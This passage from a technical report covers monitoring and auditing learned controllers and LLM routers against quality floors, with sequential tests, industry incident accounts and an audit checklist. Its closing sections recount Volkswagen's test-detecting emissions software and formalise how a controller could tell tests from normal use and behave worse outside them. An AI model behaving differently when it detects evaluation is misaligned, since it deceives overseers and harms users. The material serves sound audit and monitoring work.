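- After a good window, it multiplies the score by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996.

The score is how many times more likely the whole record is from a degraded server than from a healthy one. The test raises an alarm if the score reaches 1,000. Five breaches within the first day are enough to trigger an alarm, but it takes eight or nine if they are spread out at the degraded rate.

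For a healthy server, the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 0.996 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can never go into debt has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $1,000 would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers all times together, so the test stays valid no matter when or how often anyone checks the score. If the true breach rate is below 0.1%, the average multiplier is below 1 and false alarms are even less likely.

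### How long detection takes

On a degraded server, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.005 × ln(5) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.999) ≈ 0.00406 per window.

The expected detection time is roughly the natural logarithm of the threshold divided by this growth. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses this rule to choose alert thresholds. For a threshold of 1,000, the expected detection time is 6.91/0.00406, or about 1,700 windows.

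| Test | Average growth per 5 minutes | Threshold | 5-minute windows | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One degraded server, tested alone | 0.00406 | 1,000 | 1,703 | 6 |
| 10 of 1,000 servers degraded, pooled breach rate | 0.00079 | 1,000 | 8,740 | 30 |
| 10 of 1,000 servers degraded, each server tested separately | 0.00406 | 1,000,000 | 3,407 | 12 |

The pooled test checks for a rise in the fleet's rate from 0.1% to 0.104%. It receives 1,000 windows every five minutes, but each provides very little evidence. Running a separate test for each server requires a higher threshold because any of the 1,000 tests could raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is limited to 1 in 1,000,000 for each server, the chance of any false alarm in the fleet is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the servers are correlated. This makes the threshold a thousand times higher but only doubles its logarithm, and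 therefore the detection time.

Pooling is better when every server gets slightly worse. If the rate on all 1,000 servers rose from 0.1% to 0.104%, the pooled test would still take 30 days, whereas a separate test designed for that rise would take about 166 years on each server. Operators should therefore run both pooled and per-server tests.

These times are averages and assume that windows are independent, both breach rates are known, and the test starts when the server degrades. They also leave out how far the last breach carries the score past the threshold, which adds at most 1.4 days.

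The assumption about when degradation starts matters most. On a healthy server, the score shrinks steadily, and its logarithm has typically fallen by about 19 after 28 days. If the server degraded at that point, the score would need an extra 17 days to return to 1. To avoid this delay, operators can start a new test on every server each week and divide the allowed false-alarm risk among the tests. With 52 tests a year, each threshold is 52 times higher, which adds 3.4 days to the detection time, and waiting for the next test to start adds up to a week.

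The specification's simpler rule, at most 20 breaches on any server in 28 days, does surprisingly well by comparison. A server at the degraded rate would exceed it after about 15 days. But in a fleet of 1,000 healthy servers, a server would exceed the limit by chance more than once a year on average. Some operators may prefer this rule because it is easy to explain.

A likelihood-ratio test can also miss a change it was not designed for. If the breach rate rises only to 0.2%, the score of the test above keeps falling, because it tends to rise only when the rate exceeds about 0.25%. The operators could run three tests, for rates of 0.2%, 0.5% and 2%, and average their scores. The average of fair bets is also fair, so the guarantee still holds. Detecting a rise to 0.5% would take at most about one more day.

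### Correlated data

Real windows are correlated, so breaches often come in groups. If a healthy server has five breaches in one afternoon soon after a test starts, the score passes 1,000. The guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that each new window has a 0.1% chance of a breach regardless of what happened in earlier windows.

Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed correlation in a trained controller's rewards. They assumed that the controller works in episodes, such as repeated runs of the same task, and that the episodes are independent of one another, though rewards within an episode may depend on one another in any way. Their method first records many episodes of normal operation and estimates how much the reward at each step varies and how rewards at different steps are correlated.

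The test then gives noisy steps less weight. If X is the list of rewards and Σ is their covariance matrix, the test statistic is **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹X, where **1** is a list of ones. Suppose an episode has two uncorrelated steps, with variances of 1 and 100, and the rewards at both steps fall by the same amount. Almost all the noise in the plain average comes from the second step. The weighted statistic counts that step a hundredth as much as the first, so the plain average needs about 25 times as many episodes to detect the same fall.

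To control false alarms, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the normal records, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and join them into thousands of artificial runs. They apply the full series of repeated tests to each run, then set the threshold so that only 5% of the runs raise an alarm.

They tried the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, running as a two-legged cheetah and walking as a humanoid. False-alarm rates were close to the intended 5% for each run of 30 or 50 episodes. When the penalty for movement increased, the new tests detected the fall in rewards every time, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average did not detect the fall in the pendulum task, even when the penalty was three times the original.

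The weighting can make the test miss degradation. This happened with a longer pendulum, where some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. Running conventional tests alongside the weighted one fixed the problem with little loss of sensitivity in other cases.

For the web servers, an episode would have to be a week, since weekends differ from weekdays. Greenberg and Mannor found that 300 episodes were enough for reasonable results in one task, but 300 weeks is almost six years. A fleet of 1,000 servers records 1,000 server-weeks every week, but the servers share the same traffic, so these contain much less independent information than 1,000 separate weeks. The false-alarm limit covers only a run of fixed length, which makes it weaker than an anytime-valid guarantee.

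Anytime-valid tests can fail badly on dependent data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used one to decide when a forecasting program should adapt faster. The test raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data that met its assumptions. On real data sets with no added faults, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, although its guarantee would have implied about 7 at most. Real data may contain genuine changes, so Han and Qu also ran the whole program on artificial data without any, and all 60 runs raised alarms. The program's errors therefore violated the test's assumptions even when the data had not changed, though Han and Qu did not isolate the cause.

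Each false alarm also made the program adapt more aggressively, and in one episode this raised its error to 12 times what it would otherwise have been. Before relying on such a test, operators should run it on several months of records they believe to be healthy and count the alarms. They can also count neighbouring breaches as one incident, which brings the data closer to independence.

### Monitoring a barrier certificate

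The same kind of bet can check whether a safety proof still applies. A probabilistic barrier certificate assigns a number to the system's state, and this number must never rise on average. If the real system differs from the model used in the proof, the number may start to rise on average.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that uses a betting score to detect upward drift in the barrier value, without needing a model of the system. At each step, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in the barrier value and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 2, a rise of 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.1, and an equal fall multiplies it by 0.9. The monitor sets λ using only earlier changes, increasing it after a sustained rise and setting it to zero after a fall.

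In simulations with valid certificates and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the standard version raised an alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. With two invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of starting states. From the rest, it rarely raised an alarm even though the certificates were invalid.

Cao and colleagues also tested a robot arm controlled by a large learned model. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant force on the hand, and stopped the arm when the monitor raised an alarm. This reduced the number of faulty runs in which the arm left its safe area from 83 of 180 to 19. Some exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. For these tests, they lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold,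 the arm left the safe area in about 40 faulty runs (22%).

An alarm shows that the proof's condition has failed, but the system may still be safe. In one simulated system, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe. The guarantee applies to one run at a time because the score restarts with each run. A web server's run has no natural end, so its operators would have to divide the false-alarm risk over time, as with the weekly tests.

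### Very small regressions at Meta

The strongest production evidence comes from FBDetect, which Meta had used for seven years by 2024. It monitors about 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of services on millions of servers (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *FBDetect*). It can detect a rise in a service's processor use of as little as 0.005 percentage points. In Meta's largest service for running web code, the median rise was 0.048 points.

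FBDetect finds such small changes by regularly sampling which subroutines (small units of code that each do one job) are running, then measuring each one's share of processor use. A rise of 0.005 percentage points is too small to see in the total, but it is a 5% increase for a subroutine that uses 0.1% of processor time. For the smallest changes, FBDetect compares 4 hours of data with the previous 10 days, then waits 6 more hours to see whether the change lasts. A separate method looks for gradual growth after removing daily and weekly patterns.

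Most of the work is rejecting false alarms. In one month, the search for sudden changes in that service produced 3.96 million candidates. Discarding temporary changes left about 10,850, and applying further filters and merging duplicates left 210. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of that month's reports and judged 21 (30%) to be false. Most of the false reports came from code that had moved from one subroutine to another. The overall false-alarm rate is unknown because developers closed or ignored the other reports without a verdict.

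The rate of missed regressions is even harder to measure. Yoon and colleagues looked at the service's four recorded performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect had caught two, but developers did not act in time. It had never received the relevant data for the third, and the fourth was unrelated to changes in code or settings. Small regressions that nobody noticed would not appear in these records.

Meta (2026) reported in April that FBDetect was catching thousands of regressions a week and that a coding agent now drafts fixes for developers to review. Wang, Chow and colleagues examined 486 regressions that Meta's pre-release tests had also reported. Developers had ignored the earlier warning in 482 cases, and 262 of those warnings were correct.

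This record shows that very small changes are detectable in a large fleet, but the 0.005-point figure does not apply to a performance floor. It is for processor use, which FBDetect can divide among thousands of subroutines. The published thresholds for the throughput of whole services are 5%. FBDetect also looks mainly for the effects of changes to code and settings, whereas a learned controller can get worse without any such change. As FBDetect does, operators of the web servers should divide their data finely, for example by server, type of request and frequency setting, so that a local loss stands out.

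Mozilla's experience testing Firefox also suggests that false alarms are hard to avoid. According to *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), at least one in eight groups of alerts was false, and the recorded number of missed regressions is probably too low.

### A changed workload or a worse controller

When a test raises an alarm on the web servers, the operators should first switch the affected servers to full frequency, because the slowdown harms users whatever its cause. They then need to use the held-out group to determine whether the controller has changed or the traffic has become harder to serve, because the slow share alone doesn't distinguish between the two. The figures below come from the queue model and assume that the learned controller keeps each server at a steady frequency.

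| Situation | Slow share, learned controller | Slow share, held-out group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 60 requests a second, 83% of full frequency | 1.0% | 0.034% | 30 |
| Load rises to 63 requests a second | 1.8% | 0.061% | 30 |
| Controller lowers frequency to 80% | 1.8% | 0.034% | 55 |

The operators should look at the ratio between the groups, not the difference. Extra load widens the difference from about 1.0 to 1.8 points even though the controller's behavior hasn't changed. In this model, extra load multiplies both slow shares by the same factor, so the ratio changes only when the controller's frequency does. This will hold only roughly on real servers, so operators should also compare the groups at similar loads.

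*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that predict which borrowers will default. Its monitor takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests only whether the model's risk scores still predict which loans default. A recession that raises every borrower's risk of default equally therefore does not trigger the monitor.

The controller may be at fault even if the ratio has not changed. A good policy should have raised the frequency when the load rose, and one that did not may need retraining on heavier traffic. If the ratio has changed, the controller may be making different decisions, or the same decisions may have different effects, for instance because hot processors run below the requested frequency. A log of requested and actual frequencies would distinguish these cases.

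Operators can also replay the same recorded hour of traffic on a few servers every day, once with the learned controller and once at full frequency. The traffic never changes, so if both results get worse, the cause is the machines or their software. If only the learned controller's result gets worse, the cause is the controller or how the servers behave at lower frequencies.

Li uses fixed material in this way to check a language model that scores a chatbot's answers. An update to the scoring model can look like a change in the chatbot, so the monitor regularly gives the scoring model a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. If its scores on those answers change, the scoring model has changed. This check correctly identified a new version of the scoring model in all 60 runs and a stricter scoring instruction in 110 of 120.

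The check on the fixed set has to work faster than the main alarm, or operators will blame the chatbot before they have evidence that the scoring model is at fault. For the web servers, operators can do the equivalent by sending test requests with a known delay through the load balancer and checking that its log records that delay correctly. Running this check every hour would expose a faulty timer long before a test that takes 12 days could lead them to blame the controller.

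## Language-model services that trade answer quality for computing cost

ChatGPT, Claude and similar services run on large language models, neural networks that write text in small pieces called tokens. Every token takes computation, and a large model needs more per token than a small one. A provider can save money by sending easy questions to a small model, using a program called a router to pick the model for each question. The provider can also have a model write fewer "thinking" tokens, the working it produces before its answer. The amount of thinking depends on an effort setting, which the provider, the user or a program can choose.

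The performance floor for such a service is a minimum answer quality, which is much harder to measure than delay. A load balancer can time every request, but someone has to check an answer to know whether it is right, and for a legal question that might take an expert an hour. Providers therefore rely on proxies such as users' ratings, test questions with known answers, or a second model that grades the first model's answers.

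### How a learned router chooses

To train a router, engineers collect questions that several models have answered, with a grade and a cost for each answer. The router learns to predict how well each model would answer a new question. *R2-Router* (2026) also predicts the quality each model would reach at several levels of cost. It then selects the model and cost with the highest score

(1 − λ)·Q − λ·C,

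where Q is the predicted quality, C is the cost and λ is a weight that the user sets.

Suppose a small model has a computing cost of 0.1 and a large one 0.5. On some question, the small model has an 80% chance of being right and the large one 95%. With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0.62 and 0.66, so the question goes to the large model. With λ = 0.3, they are 0.53 and 0.515, so it goes to the small one. At that weight, the small model would also get a question it has only a 40% chance of answering correctly, against 50% for the large one. The score includes no minimum quality, so it has the same weakness as the weighted rewards discussed earlier.

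Changing the weight given to cost can also change which router is best. *LLMRouter* (2026) compares eleven routers. The one that ranked first on general language tasks when only quality counted fell to tenth under the most cost-sensitive setting. Always using the largest model cost the most but gave only mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the questions it failed. An operator who sets a floor relative to the largest model may therefore set it too low.

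OpenAI kept training GPT-5's router after release. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the training signals as including users switching models, users' preferences between responses, and measured correctness. Switching and preferences are weak evidence of quality, since a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to switch.

### Average quality and reliable quality

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) treats the floor as a constraint. The router minimizes average cost while keeping average quality at or above a set level, typically 95–99% of what the strongest model achieves on the same questions. A floor on the average still allows large losses on a small share of questions. If 90% of questions are easy and the router matches the strongest model on those, it can lose half of that model's quality on the hard 10% and still meet a 95% floor.

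*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows that a model with high average accuracy can still be unreliable. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these results, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a group's four variants four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

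Small error rates add up when a model has to answer each question correctly 16 times, but they add up more slowly when the errors fall on the same questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right on 70% of questions. It did so on 92.4%, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it failed only sometimes, which are the only ones where asking again can help.

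The effect of the effort setting matters most for a controller that saves computation:

| Model | Effort | Thinking tokens per answer | Right on one try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest | 204 | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 14 | 94.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Highest | 9,852 | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Low | 787 | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Highest | 6,340 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
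| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 32 | 79.3% | 35.3% |

At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps 97% of its single-try quality, so it would pass a 95% floor on average quality, but its chance of getting all 16 answers right drops by 18 points. Cutting Gemini 4 Neon's thinking by 92% did no measurable harm. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's effort reduced its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 on questions about images. Operators therefore can't assume that an effort level that is safe for one model or task is safe for another.

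Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed to answer correctly, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower. The comparison between effort levels is still fair because both levels were tested on the same questions.

A better floor would set a separate limit for each type of question and require repeated success. For example, every week, for each of ten question types, the service might have to answer at least 90% of a fixed test set correctly on all four tries. Operators can also send a random 1% of live questions to both the strongest model and the one the router chose, then grade both answers. The web servers' operators cannot make this kind of comparison, because each request runs at only one frequency. Comparing answers this way works less well for long tasks, where an early answer changes the later questions.

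### What routers with guarantees promise

Several routers from 2026 come with a stated guarantee, but the guarantees cover less than a user might assume. *RACER* (2026) selects a set of models for each question and limits the chance that the set contains no model able to answer it. Another step then has to combine the models' answers, so the final answer can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. For example, if one model in a set of three is right and the other two make the same mistake, a majority vote returns the mistake.

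*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) limits the share of wrong final answers, which is closer to a performance floor. It tests this on multiple-choice questions, sending some to a small model and the rest to a thinking model that uses more computation. The method met its target at every error limit tested, but so did a baseline that split the questions between the models at random. The learned choice used 12–19% less computation than the baseline at the same error rate. The limit applies to all questions together, so errors could still concentrate in one subject.

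Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful test of such promises in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*. Their routers may decline a question, so the contract sets both a maximum error among answered questions and a minimum share of questions answered. They built many candidate routers from recorded answers in 19 task families, audited them on separate questions, and checked the selected router on questions that neither step had used.

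| Rule for releasing a router | Cases in which a router was released | Released routers that broke the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes the audit | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Router chosen on other data, then audited | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| Must pass with 5 points to spare | 87.7% | 7.3% |
| Must pass with 10 points to spare | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC-P, their own method | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Formal test corrected for many candidates | 78.4% | 0.1% |

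Nearly a third of the passing routers with the lowest computing cost broke the contract, by an average of 3.15 points. They failed more often by declining too many questions than by answering too many incorrectly.

Suppose the error limit is 30%, the audit has 400 questions and a router's true error rate is 32%. The router has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. If ten such routers are audited and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. An operator who picks the passing router that uses the least computation will often pick one that passed by luck, because routers that save the most computation tend to have error rates closest to the limit. Requiring a measured error rate at least 5 points below the limit cuts the chance that any of the ten passes to about 2%.

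MARC-P instead estimates how uncertain each router's audit result is, adds a margin, and picks a well-supported router among the cheaper ones. Hu and colleagues note that its low failure rate was observed but isn't guaranteed, and that its routers cost more to run. A plain 10-point margin does nearly as well, so most operators could start with that. These results don't cover changes in the questions or in the models behind the router, because the audit and the final check used the same recorded data.

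### The ChatGPT router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Users complained almost at once, and Fortune (2025) reported on 12 August that OpenAI had responded by bringing back an older model, raising usage limits and fixing what it called buggy routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Fortune that the router may sometimes have sent parts of one query to different models, though he could not confirm this. OpenAI also let users choose a mode manually (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

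On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. These users then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it made the change "to maximize choice". WIRED reported other reasons, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

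The Decoder argues that cost may also have played a part in the router's removal, though OpenAI did not give this reason. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Removing the router therefore reduced the computation used to answer free users.

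None of the reported reasons involves a breach of a quality floor. The router may well have improved answers for free users while making them wait too long. Such a router needs a limit on delay as well as a quality floor, and OpenAI's users seem to have cared more about delay.

Paid users kept the router, which they could turn on or off from March 2026. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's main chat has used GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and the smaller GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users, so which model answers depends more on the person's subscription than on the question. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Luna at its highest effort was right 74.8% of the time on one try and got all 16 answers right 25.6% of the time.

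OpenAI's staff also adjust thinking time directly. On 10 January 2026, they lowered two of ChatGPT's settings because users preferred faster responses, and by mistake also lowered "Extended", the setting for people who want more thinking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. A program can count slow requests and content flags, but not slightly worse answers. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model within a week, after automated monitoring detected more content flags.

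### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of declines in Claude's answer quality. Software faults and staff decisions caused the declines, not a learned controller. The accounts are still relevant because Anthropic's tests and staged releases missed the problems, and the same tests could just as easily miss a learned router that cut computation too far.

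Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025:

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
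| Compiler fault in the step that picks the next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. The fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones.

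Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately linked the increase to the load-balancing change.

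A fault of this size barely moves an average. Suppose, for illustration, that healthy servers answer 90% of questions correctly and the wrong servers 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall quality falls by 0.24 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers would have to grade about 195,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% were misrouted, they would need about 580 of each. As with the dusty web servers, dividing the data by server helps far more than collecting more of it. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would take only about 23 answers from each.

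Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation on the live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. Live evaluation is the most important of these, because a test that bypasses the live routing can't detect a fault in it.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes that each aimed to save time or tokens:

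| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old thinking deleted when a user returned after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A fault repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had acted |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in final answers | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

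In tests, the lower effort setting had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Staff judged this a good trade, but users disagreed. Claude Code displayed notices explaining how to raise the effort, but most people stayed on the default, so in practice whoever chooses the default also determines the performance floor.

The deletion fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week. The change was supposed to save computation, but repeated deletion prevented the service from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

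Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the brevity instruction. Staff later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points on tasks that Claude completes 70% of the time, comparing two separate runs of 300 tasks would detect the drop only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,000 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions were given the same tasks.

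Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the instructions change. It also gives changes that could reduce intelligence a longer trial period and releases them gradually, and more of its staff use the public version. These steps are sensible, though gradual release helps only if someone can measure quality in each group. The company also reset usage limits for all subscribers.

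### What users measured for themselves

Users again noticed the decline first. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a long public complaint about Claude Code, based on logs of 6,852 sessions. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* covered the complaint. According to figures that Claw Times credits to The Register, the number of times Claude read code before each edit fell from 6.6 to two. A script that flagged phrases typical of giving up early or avoiding responsibility went from no alarms before 8 March to about ten a day.

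These proxies are clever because they don't require judging whether the code was correct. But they come from a single group of users, with no comparison group, and a new model may read fewer files without doing worse work. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, disputed part of the analysis. He said Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's thinking, so stored sessions contained less of it even when the model was thinking as much as before. He confirmed that the model had set its own thinking time since 9 February and that medium effort had become the default in early March.

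The complaint estimated that thinking had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. The February change or the missing text could explain that figure, but the lower default effort could not. A participant who claimed authorship of the analysis replied that Anthropic was varying the amount of thinking with load. Anthropic had said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and stored sessions without the thinking text can't show whether it did. The users were right that quality had fallen, as Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded from Anthropic's account, but they had weaker evidence about the cause.

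The published account appeared about seven weeks after the first change, a delay that a software executive criticized in LeadDev. The account did not address another complaint, reported by InfoQ (2026), that Claude Code hands some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. A test that calls the main model directly would miss any loss of quality on those tasks.

Users who depend on such a service can detect a decline in answer quality by keeping a few hundred of their own tasks with automatic checks, running them daily through the product they actually use, and applying a sequential test to the results. They need to start before the decline so that they have earlier results to compare against. Claude Code deleted old session logs by default, so most people who suspected a decline in March had no records from January for comparison.

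## Auditing a deployed controller

An auditor who did not build the system has to judge whether its controller met the performance floor. Reading the policy rarely helps, because it is hard to tell from a neural network's weights what service users received. The auditor needs both records of what the controller did and measurements that the controller could not influence.

### Records to ask for

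| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated specification with all revisions | Which floor applied on each day, and whether anyone relaxed it after a bad result | Whether the floor protects users |
| Controller versions and changes, including retraining and settings | Which policy ran on which server at the time of each breach | Whether a change caused the breaches that followed it |
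| Raw measurements, one line per request | The number of breaches under the specification's own definition | Requests that never reached the meter |
| Every fallback and override, with time and reason | How much of the good service came from the baseline controller or from staff | How the learned controller would have done in those hours |
| Breaches and their handling | How quickly staff noticed and what they did | Breaches that nobody detected |
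| Held-out comparison | What the baseline achieved with the same traffic | Faults that affect both groups, or only a few servers |

The auditor should check that the record is complete before counting breaches. In 28 days, 1,000 web servers produce 8,064,000 windows, of which 8,064 may breach the floor. If 0.5% of the windows (40,320) are missing from the log, the missing windows are five times the allowance, and the auditor cannot use the log to prove that the servers kept the floor. The gaps are unlikely to be random, because an overloaded server may fail to send its log.

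The auditor can also check records against one another. If a server drew full power for an hour, the auditor should find either a fallback in the log or a load above 75 requests a second. If there was neither, someone probably overrode the controller without recording it.

### Why the meter must be independent

A controller and an audit that use the same sensor share its errors. If the cooling controller's thermometer reads 0.3 °C too low, an audit that uses it will record a room at 24.1 °C as 23.8 °C, within its 24 °C limit.

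Choosing a policy by its measured performance makes the problem worse, because the policy with the best reading has often benefited from lucky measurement errors. If engineers compare 20 policies, each with a true slow share of 1.0%, on a meter whose random error is typically 0.1 percentage points, the lowest reading will be about 0.81%. A second meter with independent errors would read 1.0% on average for the chosen policy.

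Processors can estimate their own energy use, but the estimate leaves out fans and losses in the power supply. A meter on the rack's power feed includes both. The team that gets credit for the energy savings should not be able to change the meter's settings or delete its data.

### Measuring savings and service together

Savings and service must be measured on the same servers over the same period. Suppose a controller alternates weekly between an aggressive setting that saves 25% and breaches the floor in 0.4% of windows, and a conservative setting that saves 5% with no breaches. On average, it saves 15% and breaches the floor in 0.2% of windows, twice the allowed rate. A report that combined savings from the aggressive weeks with service from the conservative weeks would show a 25% saving and no breaches. The same error arises if operators leave fallback hours out of the energy figures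 but keep them in the service figures.

Nobody can measure what a system would have used without the learned controller, so someone has to estimate it. The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), which engineers use to settle payments for energy-saving projects, defines the saving as

saving = baseline energy ± adjustments − measured energy.

The adjustments convert the baseline to the conditions of the period under study. For a cooling plant, an engineer could fit a line to a year of monthly bills from before the change. The line might put monthly use at 20,000 kWh plus 300 kWh for each cooling degree day, a measure of how warm the weather was and for how long. A July with 200 degree days would then use 80,000 kWh. If the next July has 150 degree days and the plant uses 60,000 kWh under the learned controller, the raw saving is 20,000 kWh, or 25%. But the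 old controller would have used only 65,000 kWh in that milder month, so the adjusted saving is 5,000 kWh, or 7.7%.

The fitted model also has errors. ASHRAE Guideline 14, a standard from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, allows a calibrated building simulation a typical monthly error of up to 15% of average use. In a single month, an error that large would be almost twice a 7.7% saving. If the monthly errors are independent, the error over twelve months falls to about 15%/√12 = 4.3%. That would still fail another of the guideline's tests, which limits the uncertainty at 68% confidence to half the saving, or 3.85% here.

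The baseline for the web servers needs to be adjusted for load. Suppose a server at full frequency draws 240 W plus 1 W for every request per second, which gives the usual 300 W at 60 requests per second. If the load falls to 54 requests per second during the audit, the adjusted baseline is 294 W. A learned controller that draws 255 W then saves 13.3%, not the 15% calculated against the usual 300 W. A held-out group provides the adjusted baseline directly, because its servers receive the same traffic. The formula is more useful where there is only one plant, with no held-out group to compare.

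IPMVP also calls for adjustments when the required service changes. For example, a learned controller may save energy by letting rooms get warmer. The old controller could have saved some of that energy too if its operators had accepted warmer rooms, so the audit should not attribute all of the savings to the learned controller.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's engineers wrote a hand-coded controller that met its emissions limit only under test. It made the engine's emission controls work fully when a car appeared to be in a laboratory and less effectively on the road.

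Laboratories test a car on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. In 2013, West Virginia University engineers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much, depending on the route, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone did not explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

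Volkswagen recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update, but the regulator's new tests still found high emissions. The company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had software that detected emissions tests, after regulators had refused to approve its next models. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015 put emissions at up to 40 times the limit and covered about 482,000 cars. According to the notice, the software recognized a test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure.

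### What makes a test hard to recognize

Let D be the largest difference between the probability that a controller observes something under test and the probability that it observes the same thing in normal use, taken over everything it could observe. If D is 0, testing and normal use look identical to the controller, and if D is 1, it can always tell them apart. Any rule for recognizing a test can trigger at most D more often under test than in normal use, so the share of time a controller behaves carelessly can be at most D higher in normal use than under test.

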